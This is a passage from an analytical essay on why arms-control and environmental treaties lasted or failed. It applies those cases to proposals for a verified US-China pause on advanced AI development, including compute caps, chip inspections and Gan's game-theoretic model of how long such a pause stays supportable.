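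The halt in nuclear testing was fragile. Time reported that Eisenhower extended the American suspension by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which complained that the suspension held up research on compact weapons. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had not agreed to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that Americans favoured testing by two to one in a July 1961 Gallup poll.

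The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and carried out 31 tests in the next three months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. A series that big takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers were almost certainly preparing while diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing about two weeks after the announcement. Two years later, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

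The present halt in nuclear testing has lasted about ten times as long. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That year governments also concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatures but has never entered into force, because it still lacks ratification by nine required states, including the United States, Russia and China. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested from 2006 to 2017 (Hall, *30 years later*, 2026).

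Testing has also become less valuable to the United States, which carried out more than half of the world's 2,000-odd nuclear tests and now maintains its weapons using computer simulations and laboratory experiments. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported specialists' view that renewed American testing would lead other countries to follow and catch up on nuclear knowledge. In 1958, both superpowers were still developing new types of warhead. The Cold War had also ended by the time the second halt began, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the lower value of testing.

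The halt in nuclear testing is now under strain. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had secretly conducted a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the worldwide sensor network works better than the treaty's negotiators expected, but that its data on the event are inconclusive. Inspectors could investigate such a suspicion only if the treaty were in force. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, though Russia and China deny having resumed it, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). In September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). As of October 2026, no state was openly violating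 the ban.

### The START treaties

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, capped the United States and the Soviet Union at 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads each, under its own counting rules, and let each side inspect the other's bases. The two presidents signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet missiles on their soil, joined the treaty and gave the weapons up. Despite the breakup, the treaty entered into force in 1994 and ran for its full fifteen years.

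START II, the follow-up to START I, never entered into force. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States withdrew from a separate treaty limiting missile defences. START I expired in December 2009, and its replacement, New START, took effect fourteen months later. The gap in inspections did no visible harm, probably because both governments were already negotiating and expected to reach a deal.

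New START allowed each side 1,550 warheads deployed on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, Vladimir Putin said it was absurd for the West to ask to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack the airfields of Russia's nuclear bombers. Whether or not he was sincere, Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict his objection, because a level of inspection that was safe in 2011 could become dangerous once one party was arming the other's enemy.

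Russia said it would still observe New START's limits, and in September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving Russia and the United States with no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Trump rejected Putin's offer that day and called for a new treaty. Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, welcomed the idea of a better treaty but wanted the limits kept for a year (*New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, 2026).

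The old treaty had also come to cover less of what mattered. It did not limit shorter-range nuclear weapons or Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo, and it did not bind China, whose arsenal may reach 1,500 warheads by 2035. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) say they think this growth has made two-party treaties inadequate. China has little reason to accept a limit now, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

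Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, and they announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States has also been pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

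### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, a level suited to power stations, and could hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. These limits were meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year, giving other countries longer to respond.

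Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had extensive access to Iran's reactors and enrichment plants but no routine access to its military bases. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran would probably have refused easy access to the bases, because the United States could have used what inspectors learned to choose targets. Imperfect monitoring may be enough if it makes cheating likely to fail.

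The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, withdrew the United States from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the main restrictions would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Iran waited about a year for the other parties to make up for the lost trade, then exceeded the limits in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, which takes little further work to raise to the 90 percent used in weapons.

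Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in September Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal to restore United Nations sanctions. By February 2026 inspectors had not returned to the most important sites, and a war with Iran followed. Nobody can know whether the deal would have prevented the fighting, especially since its limits would have started to lapse. But its collapse deprived governments of their best information about Iran's programme.

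### A ban that industry came to support

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the five agreements. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They tightened the schedule in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to stop producing most of these chemicals by 1996. Countries have now phased out about 99 percent of the substances the protocol originally controlled, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

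DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to regulation in 1986 and promised two years later to stop making them. It expected to sell the replacements, and it preferred an international rule to an American one that would have put it at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Many of the substitutes were not yet on sale when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, so the treaty helped create the market that then sustained it. Poorer countries got ten extra years and money to convert their factories. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, which gave them a reason to do so.

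Governments report their own production, and scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell back. The cheating lasted several years without endangering the agreement, because no country could gain a decisive advantage from it.

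The protocol is also easy to change. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a vote that binds all of them, without ratifying a new treaty. When the first generation of substitutes turned out to warm the climate, members agreed in 2016 to cut those too, although that change needed ratification.

Advanced AI lacks most of these advantages. Governments and companies want it far more than anyone wanted a particular spray-can gas, and no cheap substitute is as powerful. The closest thing to a substitute would be narrow AI tools that provide much of the medical and economic benefit without the danger. If these tools were good enough, the companies selling them might come to prefer a ban on the more dangerous systems.

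### Expiry dates and withdrawal clauses

New START had a ten-year term that the parties could extend once by up to five years, which they did in 2021. The Washington treaty, by contrast, would have continued after 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice. The Iran deal set limits on centrifuges for ten years, limits on enrichment levels for fifteen, and some monitoring of uranium supplies for twenty-five. The test-ban treaty has no end date, but a member may leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Many other arms control treaties have a similar clause.

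Treaty designers include such clauses because governments sign without knowing who will gain most. In 2001 the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that a limited term lets the parties see how an agreement works and then renegotiate it. A limited term also lowers the stakes of the first bargain, so rivals have less reason to hold out for better terms, the problem Fearon described. A lawful way out can also persuade a sceptical legislature to ratify.

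An agreement that continues by default is harder to lose through neglect than one with a fixed end date. Japan had to denounce the Washington treaty openly and wait two years to leave it, whereas the United States could lose New START's limits by doing nothing. Continuation by default would not have stopped a government determined to leave, but in 2026 Russia was offering to keep the limits and neither side had announced a plan to exceed them.

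A notice period is useful if it is longer than the departing party needs to gain a dangerous lead. Japan began its giant battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and commissioned it four years later, so two years' notice gave its rivals time to start building too. Three or six months might be too short for AI if the American lead over China is as narrow as Amodei believes. A party could also prepare secretly before giving notice, as the Soviet Union did in 1961 before it announced new tests. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by requiring inspections to continue throughout the notice period.

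### Leaders who did not make the promise

Changes of leadership contributed to the end of the Washington treaty, the Iran deal and New START. The Iran deal was especially exposed because Barack Obama made it as a political commitment rather than a treaty requiring the Senate's consent, so his successor, Donald Trump, could leave by restoring sanctions. But Senate approval offers limited protection, since George W. Bush withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002 and Trump withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote.

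A small risk at each change of government adds up. If every new American administration had a one-in-ten chance of abandoning an agreement (an invented figure), the agreement would have less than an even chance of surviving seven presidential terms, or 28 years. Broad support at home reduces the risk at each change. Companies that had invested in CFC substitutes gave later governments a reason to keep the Montreal Protocol. But few American businesses had anything to lose when Trump left the Iran deal, partly because other American sanctions had kept most of them out of Iran.

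New leaders can also rescue agreements. Joe Biden extended New START in 2021, two days before it would have expired, after Trump had let most of his term pass without agreeing to an extension. An agreement that depends on who holds office can therefore come close to collapse several times, and its survival may be partly due to luck.

Shifts in power undermine agreements more slowly. Japan wanted a larger share of naval tonnage than it had accepted in 1922, and the growth of China's arsenal weakened the American case for a treaty with Russia alone. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible between a country that wants to preserve the existing order and one that wants to overturn it. Japan's conduct in the 1930s supports this claim, but the 1963 test treaty and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972 are evidence against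 it, since the Soviet Union was dissatisfied with the existing order when it signed them.

### How much undetected cheating matters

None of the five agreements ended because of secret cheating. Japan gave notice, the Soviet Union announced its tests, Russia publicly suspended inspections, and the United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting compliance. This suggests that designers of an AI agreement should worry about open departure as much as hidden breakout. But if Coe and Vaynman are right that governments mainly sign agreements when they expect to catch cheating, then successful secret violations should be rare among signed agreements, even if fear of cheating prevented many other agreements from being signed.

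The 1972 convention banning biological weapons shows that a treaty can survive while a member violates it. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme while belonging to it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. The convention still exists, so a count of surviving treaties would include it as a success.

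The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says that Washington often avoids acting on violations in order to protect an agreement. If so, some long-lived agreements have lasted partly because nobody enforced them. An AI limit could likewise outlast its usefulness if governments preferred to ignore inconclusive evidence of a breakout.

### What five cases can support

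Five cases are too few to estimate the rate at which AI agreements would end. The cases differ in the number of parties, the technology, the means of verification and the period, and any of these could explain why some lasted longer than others. The two that survive, the Montreal Protocol and the current moratorium on nuclear testing, took shape as the Cold War was ending, have worldwide membership, and restrict something the leading countries had come to value less. A fairer sample would also include proposals that never became agreements, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

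Even a few cases can disprove a universal rule. Agreements can hold without formal legal force, since the major nuclear powers have refrained from open testing for thirty years under a treaty that never took effect. They can also hold without inspectors if spies can count what is limited, as they could with battleships. Good inspections are not enough to make an agreement last, as the Iran deal showed. The best explanation for why some agreements lasted is that the banned activity had little value, but the evidence for this comes mostly from comparing two testing moratoria a generation apart.

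## How long could two rivals keep a verified AI pause?

Governments found it easier to give up nuclear tests and CFCs once they needed them less. Advanced AI would probably stay valuable throughout a pause, so both sides would remain tempted to cheat. The pause would last only while each government could detect the other's cheating early enough to respond.

### What inspectors would check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap the number of calculations used in AI training, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Governments would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that many, so leading developers had already passed the cap when the draft appeared. Governments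 would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 calculations. Developers could train freely below 10^22. Between that level and the bans, they would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list.

Inspectors can enforce a cap on calculations only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and operators would have to switch off any cluster whose work inspectors could not check.

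The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast clusters of different sizes could break the ban and how soon governments could register them.

| Computing power, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 calculations | When governments could have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
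| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The largest clusters are the easiest to find, but their operators could break the cap between inspections. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors or tamper-proof cameras on site all the time.

Better algorithms could defeat the cap without extra chips. The number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10^22 calculations, which 16 H100s can finish in about a week, would match a run of 10^24 today. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient general-purpose training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Scher and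 colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, few enough to keep track of, but they concede that a secret effort to develop a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A member suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's order, but either government could veto an order to inspect its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft agreement partly compensates by giving both governments all the inspectors' data and leaving them free to gather their own intelligence.

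The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other members could respond to a violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres, and every member would promise not to treat such strikes as aggression. A nuclear power is unlikely to keep that promise if its own data centres are struck.

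Scher and colleagues expect governments to reach this point in stages. The United States and China would start with joint declarations and early information sharing. They would then open secure channels, disclose their most consequential AI systems to each other once a year, and give notice of major training runs. Next, they would test verification methods while negotiating the caps. The ban would take effect only after that. The incident channel that the two governments promised in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist.

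### Which methods are ready

Governments could use the simplest verification methods immediately, such as sending inspectors into data centres to count chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most of the more sophisticated methods need years of research first, though physical access can often substitute for them.

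Limiting the connections between chips is one of the more promising methods. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only slow links to the outside. The group could still send out text answers, but it could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a big model together. Inspectors could also re-run a sample of a data centre's declared work and check that the results match. That requires a computing facility that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. A sealed processor beside each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared work without showing inspectors the contents. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

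Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also report in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Their choice of topic suggests that at least some experts in both countries see verification as a shared technical problem.

These methods are better at detecting the training of new models than at showing how existing models are used. That mattered less in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not yet capable enough to speed up AI research much. But by 2026, as METR found at Anthropic, AI was already a large part of why models were improving faster. Inspectors of a pause that began now would therefore also have to monitor how existing models are used, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult that would be.

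### Countries that stay outside

Any country outside the agreement could in principle build superintelligence while the members held back. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an agreement could work without every country, because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three Korean and American companies make most of the specialised memory. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea joined, countries outside the agreement could not replace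 chips that wore out or became obsolete.

MIRI's proposal adds incentives and penalties. Member countries would share computing power with each other for approved uses and ban imports of AI services from non-members. Researchers would be forbidden to help a banned project anywhere, even after moving abroad, and could be arrested if they did. Members would also monitor non-members and could sabotage a dangerous project.

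This plan is credible against outside countries that have few chips. MIRI accepts that they might eventually make up for the shortage with better algorithms, but expects this to take many years. The plan is less credible against the members themselves. The United States leads in chip design and China is building its own supply chain, so either could leave and keep its chips by ignoring the rule to hand them over. The hardest test of a pause is whether these two leading members would keep to it.

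### How long a cheat needs to catch up

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a pause that either of two countries could break in secret in *Agreements Have a Clock*. He meant the model to test plans such as Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a halt from 2035 to 2040. He took his main timing assumptions from the same group.

Suppose the country in the lead stops and its rival does not. The rival's own research closes the gap at a steady speed *a*. The rival also learns from methods that spread from the leader, which closes a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap starts at *G*, the rival draws level after

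*T* = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a rival is 100 points behind. Its own research gains 3.4 points a month, and borrowed ideas close 13.2 percent of the remaining gap each month. The rival gains 16.6 points in the first month, but its gains shrink as the gap narrows because there is less left to borrow. The formula gives 12 months for it to catch up, compared with six at the first month's pace.

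Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements. He calculated that, if both figures are right, borrowing accounts for 81 percent of the rival's early progress.

During a mutual pause the gap between the two countries stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a secret programme's speed would double with each year it was postponed. In the example, *a* would be 6.8 after one year and 13.6 after two, and the formula gives catch-up times of 8.2 and 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. If the leader can restart at once, these catch-up times are its response window. In Powell's model the rivals can see power shifting between them, but here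 the visible gap does not change.

### What deters a secret breakout

Gan gives each country a payoff of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the most advanced AI. If neither country breaks out successfully, they share control equally. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race.

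| What happens | Calculation | Worth to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Inspections change this incentive. A country that discovers a breakout in time will restart its own programme, because racing is then worth more to it than waiting, and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

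If inspections would uncover a breakout at a monthly rate *m* and the response window is *w* months, the chance that a breakout goes unnoticed throughout the window is e^(−*mw*). Cheating is then worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) on average, and it offers no advantage if this is at most the 2.5 from keeping the pause. That requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, which Gan calls the temptation to break out. If this number is *x*, *m* must be at least *x*/*w*, so halving the window doubles the detection rate needed.

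Each country must also gain at least as much from the agreement as monitoring costs it. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × *m* for each country, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The minimum *m* that deters cheating, 0.383/*w*, reaches this limit when *w* is 6.89 months. With any shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from the pause.

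Deterrence here falls far short of certain detection. With a 12-month window, the minimum monitoring would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time, and even the most monitoring both countries would fund would miss about half. A country would not gain on average by cheating in this example, but a leader who liked taking risks or overestimated the prize might still try it.

### When the pause stops being worthwhile

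Gan calls the pause supportable as long as both countries gain from signing and neither gains by secretly advancing its AI. The table shows the first two years of the example, a planned 36-month pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for it | Supportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
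| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for enough inspection to keep the pause. The pause becomes more fragile with age even though neither country has broken a promise, whereas peace between states usually becomes safer.

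Gan then varied the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |

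Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause almost to its planned end. After month 31.8, too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost rules out the pause from the start, so the inspection technology developed before a treaty matters at least as much as the treaty's wording.

In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the example raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, the countries can afford more monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

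### Rivals of nearly equal strength

The pause ends sooner if the follower relies more on its own research than on ideas borrowed from the leader, because borrowing fades as the gap closes, while the follower's own research speeds up as more chips arrive. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At Gan's standard cost, no pause could begin. At half that cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, so a pause could begin but would not last long.

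If two countries have equal AI, one that starts a secret programme takes the lead at once, and no finite amount of inspection can prevent that. How long the pause can last therefore depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead requires 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause can be sustained until month 12.4, but if it requires only six, the pause can't be sustained at all.

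A pause also ends sooner if one country expects to gain more from a race than the other. If both governments expect the leader to hold 55 percent of control after an open race, instead of half, the last month in which the pause can hold falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 percent it falls to 2.9. Gan assumes that the two countries would divide control in the same proportions under the pause, so the follower gains less from it and is more tempted to break out. Fearon found the same weakness in unequal deals.

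### When racing is too dangerous to threaten

Gan's example assumes much less danger than the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which one country developing at full speed faces a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of that scenario, a race between two countries raises the risk to 80 percent. Racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, and waiting while the rival advances is worth at least zero, so a leader that discovered cheating would do better to keep waiting. The rival would know this, so no amount of inspection could deter cheating.

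Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart one becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the standard cost of monitoring, that threat can support the pause only until month 10.4. For the first six months, the pause would have to rest on something else, such as trust or the sabotage and strikes that Scher and colleagues propose, which do not require the victim to join the race.

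A low risk does not solve the problem either. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk, the threat to restart would be credible immediately, but the countries would gain less by avoiding a race. The pause could be sustained only until month 0.1 at the standard cost, and until month 5.3 at half that cost.

### How much depends on Gan's assumptions

Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control, and small changes to them greatly affect the results. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, his formulas would give a critical window of 8.9 months, and the pause would stop being supportable shortly before month 11. If control were worth only 2, a breakout and a pause would both be worth 1.6, so nobody would need inspectors to deter cheating. How long a pause lasts may therefore depend more on how much leaders value control than on anything inspectors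 can measure.

The assumption that compute keeps growing is easier to change, because governments could limit that growth. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. In the 100-point example above, the window shrinks to 6.89 months once the rival's own research is about 2.6 times as fast as at the start. That takes about 17 months if compute doubles every six months, and about five and a half years if it doubles every two years. With no growth, the window would not shrink. But those chips also serve customers, so a cap would deny people useful services and give companies a reason to lobby against it. It would also not stop secret improvements in algorithms, which could speed up a breakout without new chips.

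Gan counts only the resources that inspections use up. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can also expose a country to attack, and this harm would add to the cost. In Gan's example, a pause becomes impossible from the start if the cost per unit of monitoring rises from 27 to more than 47, so exposed secrets would rule out a deal if they were about three-quarters as costly as the inspections themselves. The harm might also fall more heavily on one country, which could prevent a pause because both must agree to it.

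The model's response window also rests on Gan's debatable assumption that the leader has lost its position once a cheat overtakes it. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the leader's frozen AI if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. Yet the leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it quickly, for example to disable the leader's data centres. If it cannot, the model makes a pause look more fragile than it would be.

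Other simplifications make a pause look stronger. Every finding in the model is true and public, but U Thant withheld his report on Kashmir, and real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms. The leader also has a fixed 12-month head start before its own breakout would be decisive. If growing compute also shortened that time, the last supportable month would fall from 18.9 to 12.4. Even while the pause is supportable, racing remains a stable outcome, because a government that expects its rival to race will race too.

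Gan describes his dates as boundaries for the chosen inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The direction of change is better supported than the dates. When he doubled the time that AI development takes at full speed, the last supportable month moved only from 18.9 to 19.1. In every variation that had a usable window, the window shrank as compute grew.

### How alike are the United States and China?

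In the model, two near-equal rivals could hardly keep a pause, so the size of China's compute gap matters. Two analyses from Epoch AI, a research group, suggest that the gap is large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has about 7 percent of the compute of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It projects that the Chinese site will remain far behind until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

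But Gan's main example assumes an even larger gap, in which the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. At about 7 percent, the ratio between the two data centres, the window starts at 9.1 months and the pause is supportable only until month 8. At 4 percent, the ratio between Huawei and Nvidia, the last supportable month would be around month 13.

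Neither ratio compares the two countries as a whole. Chinese developers also use American chips, and Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. If China's real share is higher than in these ratios, a pause would end even sooner.

China's models may also be further behind than the six months Gan assumes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the lag could reach nine months. With that lag, the simple formula would give an 18-month window if borrowing still supplied the same share of Chinese progress.

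The United States could give itself more time to respond to a breakout by denying China chips and ideas. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds about a month and a half to the time it needs to catch up, and halving the flow of ideas from the leader adds about three months. But the same measures would improve America's prospects in an open race, so China would have less to gain from a pause and less reason to keep to it. Gan does not link the two effects, so his model cannot show which is larger. Japan's resentment of its smaller naval quota is a reason to take the second effect seriously.

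## Does a long halt make a return to racing more dangerous?

In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to keep as chips accumulate. Those chips would also make a race faster if the pause failed. Two countries that stopped in 2030 and started again in 2040 could immediately use ten years of new data centres and published research. Such a stock of unused chips, known algorithms or other resources is called an overhang, and it would make progress very fast if a halt ended.

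Much of the recent argument about overhangs concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors, who include Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

### Plan A and Plan S

In the story, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. Companies everywhere stop training new models while negotiators settle the rules, then start again under supervision. After that, AI improves mainly because companies have more compute, while regulators hold back new algorithms. By about 2035, AI can do the work of the best human experts faster and more cheaply. Governments keep it at that level for about five years while vast numbers of these systems work on alignment, and then allow superintelligence.

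Kokotajlo explained the reasons for the deal in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He wants governments to prevent an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI, so each generation builds the next one faster. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. Rivals could then catch up, and no company or country would have a monopoly.

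He also wants the parties to be able to undo the progress they make under the deal. In the story, American companies build their new data centres in Mongolia, where Chinese forces could easily destroy them, and Chinese companies build theirs in Canada, within reach of American forces. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them an encrypted message. If one country breaks the deal, the other can destroy its new compute but must expect to lose its own in return. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction.

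Plan S, which is described more briefly, is a long full stop in which nobody trains more capable AI. In a discussion with readers, a member of the AI Futures Project team wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A".

Their main reason for preferring Plan A is that treaties do not last. They cite the START treaties, which lapsed after about thirty years. The wider record supports them. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) describes two decades in which the United States and Russia ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control agreements. If a halt is going to fail anyway, Plan A's proponents would rather use the time to make AI safe, with help from very capable AI, and then go ahead deliberately. If Plan S failed, the race might resume in worse political conditions and with less alignment research done. A long halt also gives any secret project more time.

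Plan A would also reward the people living under it. In the story, the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, but the government pays every citizen a share of the gains. Under Plan S, governments would have to persuade people to forgo such wealth year after year.

### How long the authors expect a deal to last

*AI 2040* puts the chance of its own deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent, according to the newsletter writer Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026). If the yearly hazard rate *h* is constant, then (1 − *h*)^10 = 0.52, and *h* is about 6.3 percent.

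At that rate, a deal signed in 2029 has a 49 percent chance of reaching 2040 intact, a 27 percent chance of lasting twenty years and a 14 percent chance of lasting thirty. The START record gives a similar rate, with two lapses in thirty years of operation, but two events are too few to confirm it.

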